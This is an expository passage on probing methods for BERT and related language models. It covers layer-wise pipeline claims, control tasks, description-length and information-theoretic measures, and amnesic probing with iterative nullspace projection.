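In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", "china today" is a television network. The probes first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date. The part-of-speech label changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changed to organisation in layers 4 and 5. The role probe began to favour "china today" as the agent of "blacked out" only in layers 6 to 9. This sequence mostly follows the pipeline, but it includes corrections to earlier labels, which a strict pipeline doesn't allow.

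Tenney and colleagues interpret the Toronto sentence as a case where the semantic role helps BERT revise the entity type. The order of the changes is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that one caused the other. The word "playoffs" alone could have shifted the entity label towards a team. The predictions at successive layers also come from separately trained probes, so a change may come partly from the probes rather than from BERT. Tenney and colleagues also looked for ambiguous sentences, where the probes were unsure on average about at least two labels, so these cases don't show how often BERT departs from the usual order.

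### Dutch text and question answering

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, tested whether the order is specific to English and to BERT's original training. They used Dutch text to probe BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They used four tasks, covering parts of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference.

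Both models roughly followed the pipeline order, but multilingual BERT's weights always peaked in an earlier layer. For parts of speech and dependencies, de Vries and colleagues got nearly the same curves from two collections of text in different genres. The weights therefore depend more on the task and the model than on the text.

A closer look at parts of speech complicated the picture. De Vries and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the 13 layers, including layer 0, in both models. All 26 probes labelled 85 per cent of the test words correctly, which left 1,720 words on which at least one probe failed. On these difficult words:

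- Scores for small, fixed classes such as pronouns and determiners rose for about six layers and then stayed level.
- Nouns reached high scores early, while scores for verbs kept improving for several more layers.
- Adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognise in the later layers.

A single "part-of-speech layer" would average over these differences. The declines also explain why the score of a probe on one layer can fall while the score of a (cumulative) probe on all layers up to it rises. If a layer makes some words easier to label and others harder, the cumulative probe can still use the lower layers for the words that became harder.

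Van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, examined BERT models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, to find the answer to a question in a passage of text. In one artificial example, the question is what Emily is afraid of, and the passage contains the sentences "Emily is a wolf" and "Wolves are afraid of cats". To answer "cats", a model has to link Emily to wolves and then find what wolves are afraid of.

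Van Aken and colleagues probed each layer separately. The score for entities rose first, the scores for coreference and relations peaked later, and the score for identifying the sentences with the facts needed for the answer peaked last. Fine-tuning hardly changed the scores for entities, coreference and relations, except in the last layers of one large model, where they dropped. The pipeline-like order in these models therefore comes mostly from the original training.

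The researchers also reduced the vectors to two dimensions and plotted them for individual questions. They describe four phases. Words first cluster by topic, then entities move close to their attributes, then the question moves close to the relevant facts, and finally the answer separates from everything else. The probe scores indicate that these phases overlap. The plots are weaker evidence than the probes because they show selected examples. When a model confidently gave a wrong answer, the same phases appeared around the wrong word.

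### The distance between words

Coreference often connects words that are far apart, while a part of speech belongs to a single word. The order of the tasks across BERT's layers might therefore reflect distance instead of a progression from grammar to meaning. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) tested this in BERT-base with all the tasks except part-of-speech tagging. It defined an example's context length as the distance from the start of the earliest span to the end of the latest one.

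For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer increased as Tenney et al. included examples with longer contexts. The ranking of two tasks can therefore depend on how many long-context examples each data set contains. The table illustrates this with hypothetical expected layers.

| Task | Short contexts | Long contexts | Share of long contexts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
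| Dependencies | 2 | 5 | 80% | 4.4 |
| Entities | 3 | 6 | 20% | 3.6 |

Dependencies come one layer earlier than entities in both columns, but about one layer later in the average. Slobodkin and colleagues found a real case of this kind. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every range of context lengths, but dependencies that spanned at least nine words had a higher expected layer than entities in the three-to-five-word range.

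They then gave pairs of tasks the same mix of context lengths. In one pair, the gap between the tasks grew by 1.24 layers, to more than 50 times its original size. In another, it shrank by 0.73 layers, or 86 per cent. They could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by varying the mix for each task separately.

Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so context length changes the order without making it arbitrary. Some of these mixes are also unrealistic, since no ordinary text contains only long dependencies and short names. Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the 2019 findings and object only to the interpretation. Coreference does appear in late layers, but possibly because pronouns are often far from the nouns they refer to, rather than because it depends on meaning.

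### Grammar and meaning in the same layers

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) challenged the claim in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*. They first re-examined a 2019 study in which Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah applied the ten tasks of Conneau and colleagues to BERT-base. Jawahar and colleagues placed surface features in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The table lists the highest-scoring layer for each task.

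| Kind of feature | Best layer |
|---|---|
| Surface | sentence length 3, word content 4 |
| Syntactic | depth of the parse tree 6, top-level phrases 7, swapped neighbouring words 9 |
| Semantic | subject number 6, object number 7, tense 9, swapped clauses 9, replaced word 12 |

Niu and colleagues compared the ranking of tasks by best layer with the supposed order using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks. The surface features clearly come first, but the syntactic and semantic features overlap. The best layer is also a fragile measure, since the scores for tense at layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3 points.

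Part of the overlap comes from how the tasks are labeled. Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that number and tense are arguably grammatical. If the three number and tense tasks count as syntax, the syntactic tasks peak in layers 6 to 9 and the two remaining semantic tasks peak in layers 9 and 12, which fits the pipeline better. But two semantic tasks are too few to establish an order.

Niu and colleagues used the results of Tenney and colleagues to correlate each layer measure with the pipeline order of the eight tasks. The correlation was 0.933 (p = 0.0005) for the expected layer but only 0.319 (p = 0.44) for the centre of gravity. Tenney and colleagues had reported a consistent trend in both measures, but for five selected tasks. Much of the low correlation is probably due to relations and semantic proto-roles, which come last in the pipeline but have nearly equal weights on all layers,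 which puts their centres of gravity close to the middle of the network.

Even the high correlation between expected layer and pipeline order doesn't show that BERT processes meaning late. In all eight tasks, the largest gain came in one of the first four layers, and in six of them it came in the first. The tasks differ mainly in how much their scores improve afterwards. How evenly the gains spread over the layers correlated almost as strongly with the pipeline order (0.869 in absolute value). A high expected layer can therefore mean that a task's score improves a little in every layer.

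Niu and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a pipeline is inconclusive. The same data would fit a network that develops surface, syntactic and semantic information in parallel, with the semantic information spread more evenly across the layers. They also object to averaging layer numbers, because layers have an order but no fixed distance between them. A difference of half a layer has no clear meaning, but their own correlations also treat pipeline positions as evenly spaced numbers.

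They developed a probe called GridLoc, which learns separate weights over layers and word positions for each sentence. They trained it on BERT-base for the same ten tasks, from 20 random starting points. The layer with the largest weight varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of up to 2.4 layers for tense, and it also depended on the starting point. For all runs combined, τ was 0.503 for the ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks.

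The word positions the probe relied on varied less than the layers. To decode the number of the subject, for example, the probe gave the most weight to the subject noun or its ending in nearly every layer. The exception was the depth of the parse tree, for which the probe relied on prepositions around layer 3 and nouns around layer 7. So for many features, it may be easier to identify the word where BERT represents them than the layer.

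### Encoders with other training tasks

BERT's training task may also determine which layer a feature appears in. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) compared 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. BERT and XLNet learned to predict words, while ELECTRA learned to detect which words in a text another network had replaced.

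Fayyaz and colleagues first showed that learned layer weights can mislead. A layer's contribution to the probe's input depends on its weight multiplied by the length of its vectors. If the vectors in one layer have length 1 and those in another have length 10, the weights must be about 0.91 and 0.09 for both layers to contribute equally. In XLNet, the vectors at layer 0 are far shorter than those in the other layers. The large weight on layer 0 for coreference may therefore just compensate for the short vectors, although other researchers had concluded from it that XLNet relies heavily on that layer. BERT's vectors have similar lengths in all layers, so the results of Tenney and colleagues suffer less from this problem, though even small differences in length could affect them.

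Scaling all the vectors to the same length would reduce the problem. Fayyaz and colleagues instead probed every layer separately and measured how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels with the help of a probe. This number, the description length, is small if the probe learns the task accurately from few examples. With N examples and K possible labels, the score is

compression = N log₂ K / description length.

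For instance, encoding 1,000 labels with four options takes 2,000 bits without a probe. If a probe reduces this to 400 bits, the compression is 5. A layer that doesn't help has a compression of 1.

In all three models, compression started low, rose towards the middle layers and fell again near the end. But overall, linguistic information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that BERT and XLNet lose some of it near the output because their last layers have to recover particular words. ELECTRA is trained to detect whether each word fits its context, which requires this information up to the end. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't separate the effect of the training task from the other differences between the models.

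These differences concern the depth of linguistic information in general, so BERT's layer numbers can't be used for another model. The order of the tasks could still hold, because all of them could move up or down together. A network also needs enough layers for an order to appear. In ELMo, an earlier model with two recurrent layers, Tenney and colleagues found that the probes for all eight tasks gave the most weight to the lower recurrent layer.

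### An order without a pipeline

On average, the order from simpler to more complex features still holds under these tests. In BERT and its close relatives, probes can usually label parts of speech and phrases with fewer layers than they need for coreference. *Echoes of BERT* (2025) reports that newer transformers organise linguistic information in similar ways. The order is clearest between surface features and everything else. The order of grammar and meaning depends on the tasks, the mix of context lengths and the measure, and some semantic features have no identifiable layer. Kunz and Kuhlmann, in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore propose measuring how much each layer gains over the previous one instead of looking for the highest-scoring layer.

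The stronger claim, that BERT works like a pipeline, requires later steps to depend on earlier ones. An average order can't show this. If BERT worked out parts of speech in three layers and coreference in ten, starting both from the same word vectors and never using one for the other, the probes would still find parts of speech first, just as in a pipeline. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to remove the part-of-speech information from a low layer and check whether coreference becomes harder to decode higher up.

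## Control tasks: whether the probe finds a feature or learns it

The edge probes that Tenney and colleagues trained on BERT had a hidden layer, so they could have learned part of each task themselves.

In the extreme case, a probe can learn nearly the whole task itself. Suppose every word has a random vector, the same wherever the word occurs. These vectors contain no grammar, but a flexible probe with enough labelled text can learn each vector's part of speech and then do well on new sentences made of the same words. It could do the same with any layer whose vectors identify the words.

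Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a probe on arbitrary labels to measure how much the probe itself can learn.

### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo's two recurrent layers on about 40,000 training sentences. In the real task, the probe receives one word's activation vector and predicts which of 45 part-of-speech tags is correct. They built the control task as follows:

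1. For every word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
2. Give the word this tag wherever it occurs, in both the training and the test sentences.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activation vectors, with the random tags as labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

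For example, the labels for one sentence could look like this:

| Word | the | dog | chased | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real task | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun |
| Control task | noun | verb | noun | noun | preposition |

Every occurrence of "the" has the same random label, so a probe that has memorised that label will also be right about "the" in new sentences. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help, and the probe can only guess the labels of words missing from the training sentences.

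The second real task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A subject, for example, depends on its verb. For the control version, Hewitt and Liang randomly gave each word one of three rules: always choose itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word.

### Similar accuracy, different selectivity

The table compares simple probes with probes that have one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units, all trained on ELMo's first layer. The bilinear probe scores each pair of words with a formula that is linear in each word's vector. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

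| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

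Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raises its accuracy by 0.1 points on part of speech and by 21.6 points on the control task. The larger probe could therefore have memorised the real tags, though this doesn't prove that it did. The linear probe is nearly as accurate on the real tags and much worse at memorising, so its accuracy is better evidence that ELMo represents part of speech.

The dependency results are harder to interpret. The hidden layers raise accuracy by 3 to 5 points, perhaps because ELMo represents some of the sentence structure nonlinearly. But selectivity is near zero, so the gain may also come from what the probes learned themselves.

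Hewitt and Liang found that most of the larger probes' capacity was unnecessary. Reducing the hidden units from 1,000 to 10 lowered part-of-speech accuracy only from 97.3 to 97.2 per cent, but lowered control accuracy from 92.8 to 80.6 per cent. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to limit probes' capacity, but it did not reliably raise selectivity. For the part-of-speech probe with two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

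The probes also made different mistakes. Those with a hidden layer were better at telling adjectives from nouns, but they often labelled singular names ending in "s" as plural, as with "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes combined separate signs that a word is a name and that it is plural into a label that doesn't reflect what ELMo represents.

### Which layer of ELMo represents part of speech?

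Several earlier studies found that probes label parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but the second layer has higher selectivity. The table shows the linear probe's results, including results for an untrained recurrent network that receives ELMo's word vectors.

| Network | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
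| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, and that the word's identity helps it predict the tag. The first layer's small advantage in accuracy could then come from word identity rather than from a better representation of part of speech.

This is a good reason to distrust the ranking by accuracy, but it doesn't show that the reverse ranking is correct. The second layer is more selective only because its control accuracy is 6 points lower. A layer's selectivity could rise because it lost information about word identity, even if it represented part of speech no better than before.

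*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection. Its method trains a prompt that gets the frozen language model to produce the label. The method scored 74.5 per cent on a part-of-speech control task, which would mean low selectivity. But accuracy on the control task dropped when the model had random weights, so the score depended on the model's representations as well as on the probe's ability to memorise.

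### Untrained networks as a baseline

An untrained network can also serve as a baseline to help estimate how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the network's training. Chrupała and Alishahi used this baseline for bracketed sums.

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared an untrained LSTM with LSTMs trained on language modelling, translation and other tasks. The probes predicted parts of speech and supertags, which are 1,327 detailed labels for how a word combines with its neighbours. When the probes were trained on all the labelled data, the untrained network was only 3 points behind the best of the trained networks on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags.

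With probes trained on 1 per cent of the data, the untrained network fell below every trained network and below a simple rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. The best trained network lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags.

Zhang and Bowman suggested that with enough data, a probe can memorise combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify neighbouring words from a single activation vector. The probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. The activations of a random recurrent network therefore contain enough information about the context for a probe to learn the task, although the network has learned no grammar.

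### Measuring effort in bits

Reducing a probe's training data or its size can separate real features from memorised labels, but the experimenter has to decide how much to reduce them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combined a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it in a single measure, description length. Fayyaz and colleagues later used this measure to compare BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA.

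The measure imagines a sender who has the activation vectors and their labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The sender transmits the first few labels without a probe. Both then train identical probes on these labels, and the sender uses the probe to encode the next block. They retrain after each block until the receiver has all the labels. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a label at 50 per cent costs 1 bit and one at 93 per cent costs about 0.1. If the first block has t labels with K options each, the total is

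description length = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p,

where the sum covers all later labels and each p comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks.

In a hypothetical example, probes on two layers have to transmit 1,000 binary labels. After training on all of them, both probes classify 97 per cent of new examples correctly.

| Labels | Bits per label, layer A | Total, layer A | Bits per label, layer B | Total, layer B |
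|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.3 | 180 |
| All | | 230 | | 510 |

The probe on layer A finds a rule after a few examples, while the probe on layer B needs hundreds, perhaps because it has to memorise individual words. Their final accuracy doesn't show this difference, but layer B's description length is more than twice layer A's.

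Voita and Titov applied the measure to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using the probe with two hidden layers.

| Layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Kilobits, real task | Kilobits, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the control task has the higher accuracy, because each word has the same vector and the same random label wherever it appears. But the random labels take about 75 per cent more bits, since the probe has to learn them word by word.

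Description length also ranks the first layer above the second, which is the opposite of selectivity's ranking. Accuracy can't resolve the disagreement, because its ranking of the two layers changed when Voita and Titov started the probe from different random weights. Which layer represents part of speech better therefore depends on whether the measure is how quickly a probe can learn the tags or how much better it learns them than arbitrary labels.

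A second version of the measure adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits for the labels. It also removes hidden units that the probe doesn't need. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

The two versions put the results in the same order but sometimes differ on their size, though Voita and Titov report that they agree. For semantic roles, the first version gave 381 kilobits for the word vectors, 365 for an untrained network's first layer and 212 for the trained network's, so random mixing of context hardly helped. The second version gave 411, 306 and 228, so the untrained network achieved more than half of the trained network's improvement over the word vectors.

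### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that experimenters should not restrain their probes at all. If the purpose of probing is to find out how much information a representation R contains about a feature T, the quantity to estimate is their mutual information, I(T; R). A probe gives a lower bound:

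I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the feature without the representation, and H_q(T | R) is the average number of bits per label that the probe still needs. A better probe needs fewer bits, which brings the bound closer to the true value. In English, part of speech has an uncertainty of 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors contain at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. On this view, asking whether the representation encodes a feature or the probe has learned the task is a false choice.

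The argument also casts doubt on probing as a whole. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so by the data processing inequality they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors, so they can't contain less either. Every sentence representation of this kind, trained or not, then contains the same amount of information about grammar as the sentence itself.

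From one layer to the next, this limit applies to all of a layer's vectors together, so a single word's vector can still gain information about the rest of the sentence.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. They argue that because each word's random label never varies with context, the task lacks the ambiguity of real language, and the ideal solution is to look up each word. Choosing the most selective probe therefore means choosing one that is bad at memorising, although knowing a language includes memorising words. They see the mistakes with names ending in "s" as a reason to use an even better probe, since the linear probe made more mistakes overall.

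Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show why the theory is hard to apply. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, in 11 languages. BERT's vectors identify the word, so they can't contain less information about its part of speech than fastText's. Yet the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, BERT's probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, while fastText's left only 0.23. With limited training data, even the strongest probes measured how easily they could extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues say future work should define ease of extraction more rigorously.

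### The case for simple probes

One defence of simple probes is to define information relative to the probe. *Conditional probing* (2021) uses V-information, which counts only what a chosen family of probes, V, can extract. A network's computation can increase V-information, even though it can't increase mutual information.

Suppose a layer has two units, each randomly 0 or 1, and the feature is whether they differ. The layer determines the feature, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. But a linear probe can do no better than guess, so the linear V-information is 0. If the next layer has a unit that is 1 when the two values differ, the linear V-information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same. A linear probe can therefore detect that the network computed the feature between the two layers, while an ideal probe would decode it equally well from both.

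*Conditional probing* uses another baseline, a simpler representation such as the word vectors. It compares a probe that receives only this representation with one that also receives the layer. The difference in their performance shows what the layer adds.

Simplicity alone isn't a good criterion either. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) agree that accuracy alone reveals nothing about a representation, but they found that very simple probes almost always score higher on one-hot vectors than on BERT's representations. A one-hot vector encodes only a word's identity, with a separate position for every word, so it's the easiest possible input for a task that depends mostly on the word itself.

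"Pareto Probing" recommends plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes and keeping those that no other probe beats on both. It notes that description length depends on prior assumptions about which probes count as simple. It also argues that some common probing tasks are too simple, because labelling single words barely separates BERT from fixed word vectors, while working out the full grammatical structure of a sentence produces a wide gap.

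Control tasks and control functions may be more similar than they seem. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* replaces control tasks with control functions, which remove the context from each vector, and measures how much information is lost. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows mathematically that this loss and selectivity have very similar errors when both use the probe's cross-entropy. The experiments are less conclusive, since in English the two criteria had a correlation of only 0.16 across probes, though this was about as high as the correlation between accuracy and cross-entropy within either criterion.

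Belinkov, reviewing the debate, considers absolute claims about a representation's quality hard to defend, but thinks better controls allow relative claims, such as that a feature is easier to extract from one layer than from another. He recommends measuring complexity to find out how easily a feature can be extracted, and intervening in the network to find out whether it uses the feature. Ivanova and colleagues also base the choice of probe on the research goal.

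Belinkov also notes that control tasks suit features of words better than features of sentences. A word recurs in many sentences, so its random label can recur too, but most test sentences are new. He suggests using control datasets for sentences, in which every example used to train the network has the same value of the feature. Learning the feature then doesn't help the network with its training task, but Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that probes could still predict such features.

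### Controls in recent work on large models

Researchers still use these ideas on current language models, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents control tasks as a baseline for probing. But many recent studies only shuffle the labels, which is a weaker test.

The probes in *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) sort the evidence a model has received for a question into three classes. Their accuracy ranged from 69 to 91 per cent in 13 models and fell to 33.2 per cent, or chance, with shuffled labels. This rules out an error in the procedure that would produce high scores from any labels. However, one question's shuffled label does not help predict another's, so even a probe that memorised its entire training set would score at chance on new questions. Hewitt and Liang's control can measure memorisation because its random labels carry over to new sentences.

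A random direction is also a weak baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests for a direction that separates evaluations from ordinary use. In all six models, random directions had an AUC near 0.5, while the trained directions reached at least 0.7. But the test prompts for each class came from a separate collection. Random directions could score near 0.5 even if the trained directions partly detected a difference in style between the collections.

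A stronger control preserves one particular cue and removes everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activation vectors from a model's written reasoning to predict whether they lead to success. Success rates differ between positions in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among vectors at the same position, preserving each position's success rate. The real probes' AUC was higher than the shuffled controls' by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position. They may still have relied on other cues, such as question difficulty.

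*Refit the Probe* (2026) used a similar control for networks that track a value through a sequence, such as the depth of nested brackets. It swapped labels between whole sequences, which preserves patterns such as low depth at the start. On the bracket task, control probes stayed at the 24 per cent that position alone allows, while the real probes reached 100 per cent.

Other controls test whether a probe relies on the wording of the stimuli, a problem that Ettinger and colleagues tried to prevent when they designed their sentences. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with classifiers that receive only lexical features. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model was trained on benchmark questions, requires two controls: a task with random labels, and the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between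 the two sets of questions. If that classifier separates the sets as well as the probe does, the probe's score is not evidence that the model was trained on the benchmark questions.

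## Removing or changing a decoded feature: whether the network uses it

Control tasks help show whether a decoded feature comes from the network or the probe, but not whether the network uses it. Lakretz and colleagues tested this by ablating single units, such as 776 and 988, and Giulianelli and colleagues did so by correcting a network's activations partway through a sentence. Many features are spread across hundreds of units, so other researchers have removed or changed whole directions in the space of activation vectors.

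A feature can be decodable even if the network doesn't use it, because the output may depend on only some of the directions in a layer's activations. Suppose a layer has two units, the output is five times the first unit's activation, and the second unit is 1 for past tense and 0 for present. A probe can decode tense perfectly from the second unit, but changing that unit has no effect on the output. Training won't necessarily remove the tense information, since it doesn't make the output worse.

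### Features that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used control datasets of the kind that Belinkov suggests, in which a feature never varies and so can't help with the task, and then tried to decode that feature. For one dataset, they selected 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Two others had only singular subjects and only singular objects, respectively.

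For comparison, they trained the same networks on random samples of equal size from the full collection. One network added up the word vectors of each sentence, and the others were LSTMs that read the sentence in both directions. The table gives the accuracy of probes with one hidden layer; chance accuracy is 50 per cent. The LSTM in the table averages its activation vectors over the sentence.

| Feature | Word sum, random sample | Word sum, control dataset | LSTM, random sample | LSTM, control dataset |
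|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.4 | 82.2 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 76.6 | 75.7 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 75.5 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 75.5 |

In all the networks, the two versions differed by less than 3 points. The control datasets were not perfectly uniform in tense, because a parser selected the sentences and its rule for tense agreed with existing labels only 89 per cent of the time. But a few present-tense verbs were very unlikely to make tense useful for the task.

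Much of the decodable information came from the GloVe word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the LSTM on the full collection with random initial word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. With random vectors, the control datasets still gave 61 to 71 per cent, about the same as the random samples. An untrained LSTM might also score above chance, so these lower scores don't prove that training added the features.

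In an artificial version of the task, the network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. It was harder to detect in networks with fewer units, although these did the task equally well, so a network may keep irrelevant features partly because it has spare capacity.

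### Removing a feature from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a network uses a feature, removing it should make the network's predictions worse. They tested this on BERT-base, whose activation vectors have 768 numbers, with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the feature.
2. Project every activation vector onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors for which its weights give a score of zero.
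3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors and repeat both steps, until the latest probe is at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the projected vectors to the rest of the network and measure how often it predicts the right word.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original vectors and compare the results.

If a probe has a single list of weights w, the projection is

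h_new = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

In this two-dimensional example, a probe with w = (0.6, 0.8) separates two nouns from two verbs.

| Word | Original vector | Probe's score | Projected vector | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog (noun) | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| city (noun) | (3, −1) | 1 | (2.4, −1.8) | 0 |
| eat (verb) | (1, −2) | −1 | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |
| sing (verb) | (−2, −1) | −2 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 |

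For "dog", w·h is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the projection subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the vector. All four projected vectors lie on one line, and the first probe can no longer distinguish them. But a second probe can still classify three of the four words correctly, because only "sing" lies on the other side of zero. Removing that line too would leave every word at (0, 0). With 768 dimensions, the projection can be repeated many more times before every vector is zero.

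Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove each of six features from BERT's last layer. They tested BERT both with words hidden, because it normally predicts hidden words, and with every word visible, because researchers usually probe it that way. With the words visible, BERT reproduced 94 per cent of them before any feature was removed. The table shows how far this figure fell after each removal.

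| Feature | Most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words right, random removal (%) | Words right, feature removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Broad part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
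| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Removing the broad part-of-speech categories hurts BERT's performance far more than removing 264 random directions, so part of speech has a clear effect. Phrase boundaries can be decoded, but BERT apparently doesn't use them at this point in the network, since it performs slightly better without them. The dependency result is weak evidence because removing any 738 directions leaves almost nothing of the vector.

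Before anything was removed, BERT predicted hidden words correctly about 57 per cent of the time. Removing information about broad part of speech reduced this to 33.3 per cent, while removing random directions reduced it to 54.6 per cent. For dependency labels, accuracy fell to 4.67 per cent whether the label information or random directions were removed, so that test provides no evidence that BERT uses the labels.

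Accuracy fell most on small classes of words, from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent on conjunctions and from 82.3 to 16.6 per cent on determiners. On nouns it fell only from 42.9 to 34.3 per cent. Identifying the missing word as a determiner leaves few candidates, whereas identifying it as a noun leaves thousands. In some sentences the network's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say".

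Elazar and colleagues report that a feature's probe accuracy was unrelated to how much removing it hurt word prediction, with a rank correlation of 0.085 (p = 0.87). This result rests on only six features and depends on using raw accuracy. The probe for names scores 93.5 per cent, but always guessing the most common label gives 86.1. Ranking the features by their improvement over that guess raises the correlation to 0.77, which is still not significant with six features. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that accuracy doesn't establish use, since one feature that can be decoded but isn't used is enough to show this.

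Elazar and colleagues also removed features from earlier layers. With the words visible, removing part of speech did the most harm at layer 11, where the drop was 41 percentage points larger than with the random control. Tenney and colleagues had associated part of speech with BERT's lowest layers. One reason for the difference may be that BERT can restore the feature if enough layers remain. After part of speech was removed from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered it with a loss of only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points after removal from the upper layers. The layer where removal does the most harm may therefore not be the one that computes the feature.

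### What else the projection removes

Accuracy may drop after INLP for reasons other than the loss of the feature. The probes may rely on anything that correlates with the feature. For example, word position correlates with grammatical role, so removing grammatical role may also remove some information about position.

To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its output layer. With the words visible, accuracy returned to at least 92 per cent for every feature except dependency labels, where it reached only 74 per cent. This suggests that the missing labels account for most of the lost accuracy, but the retraining itself may have restored some of it.

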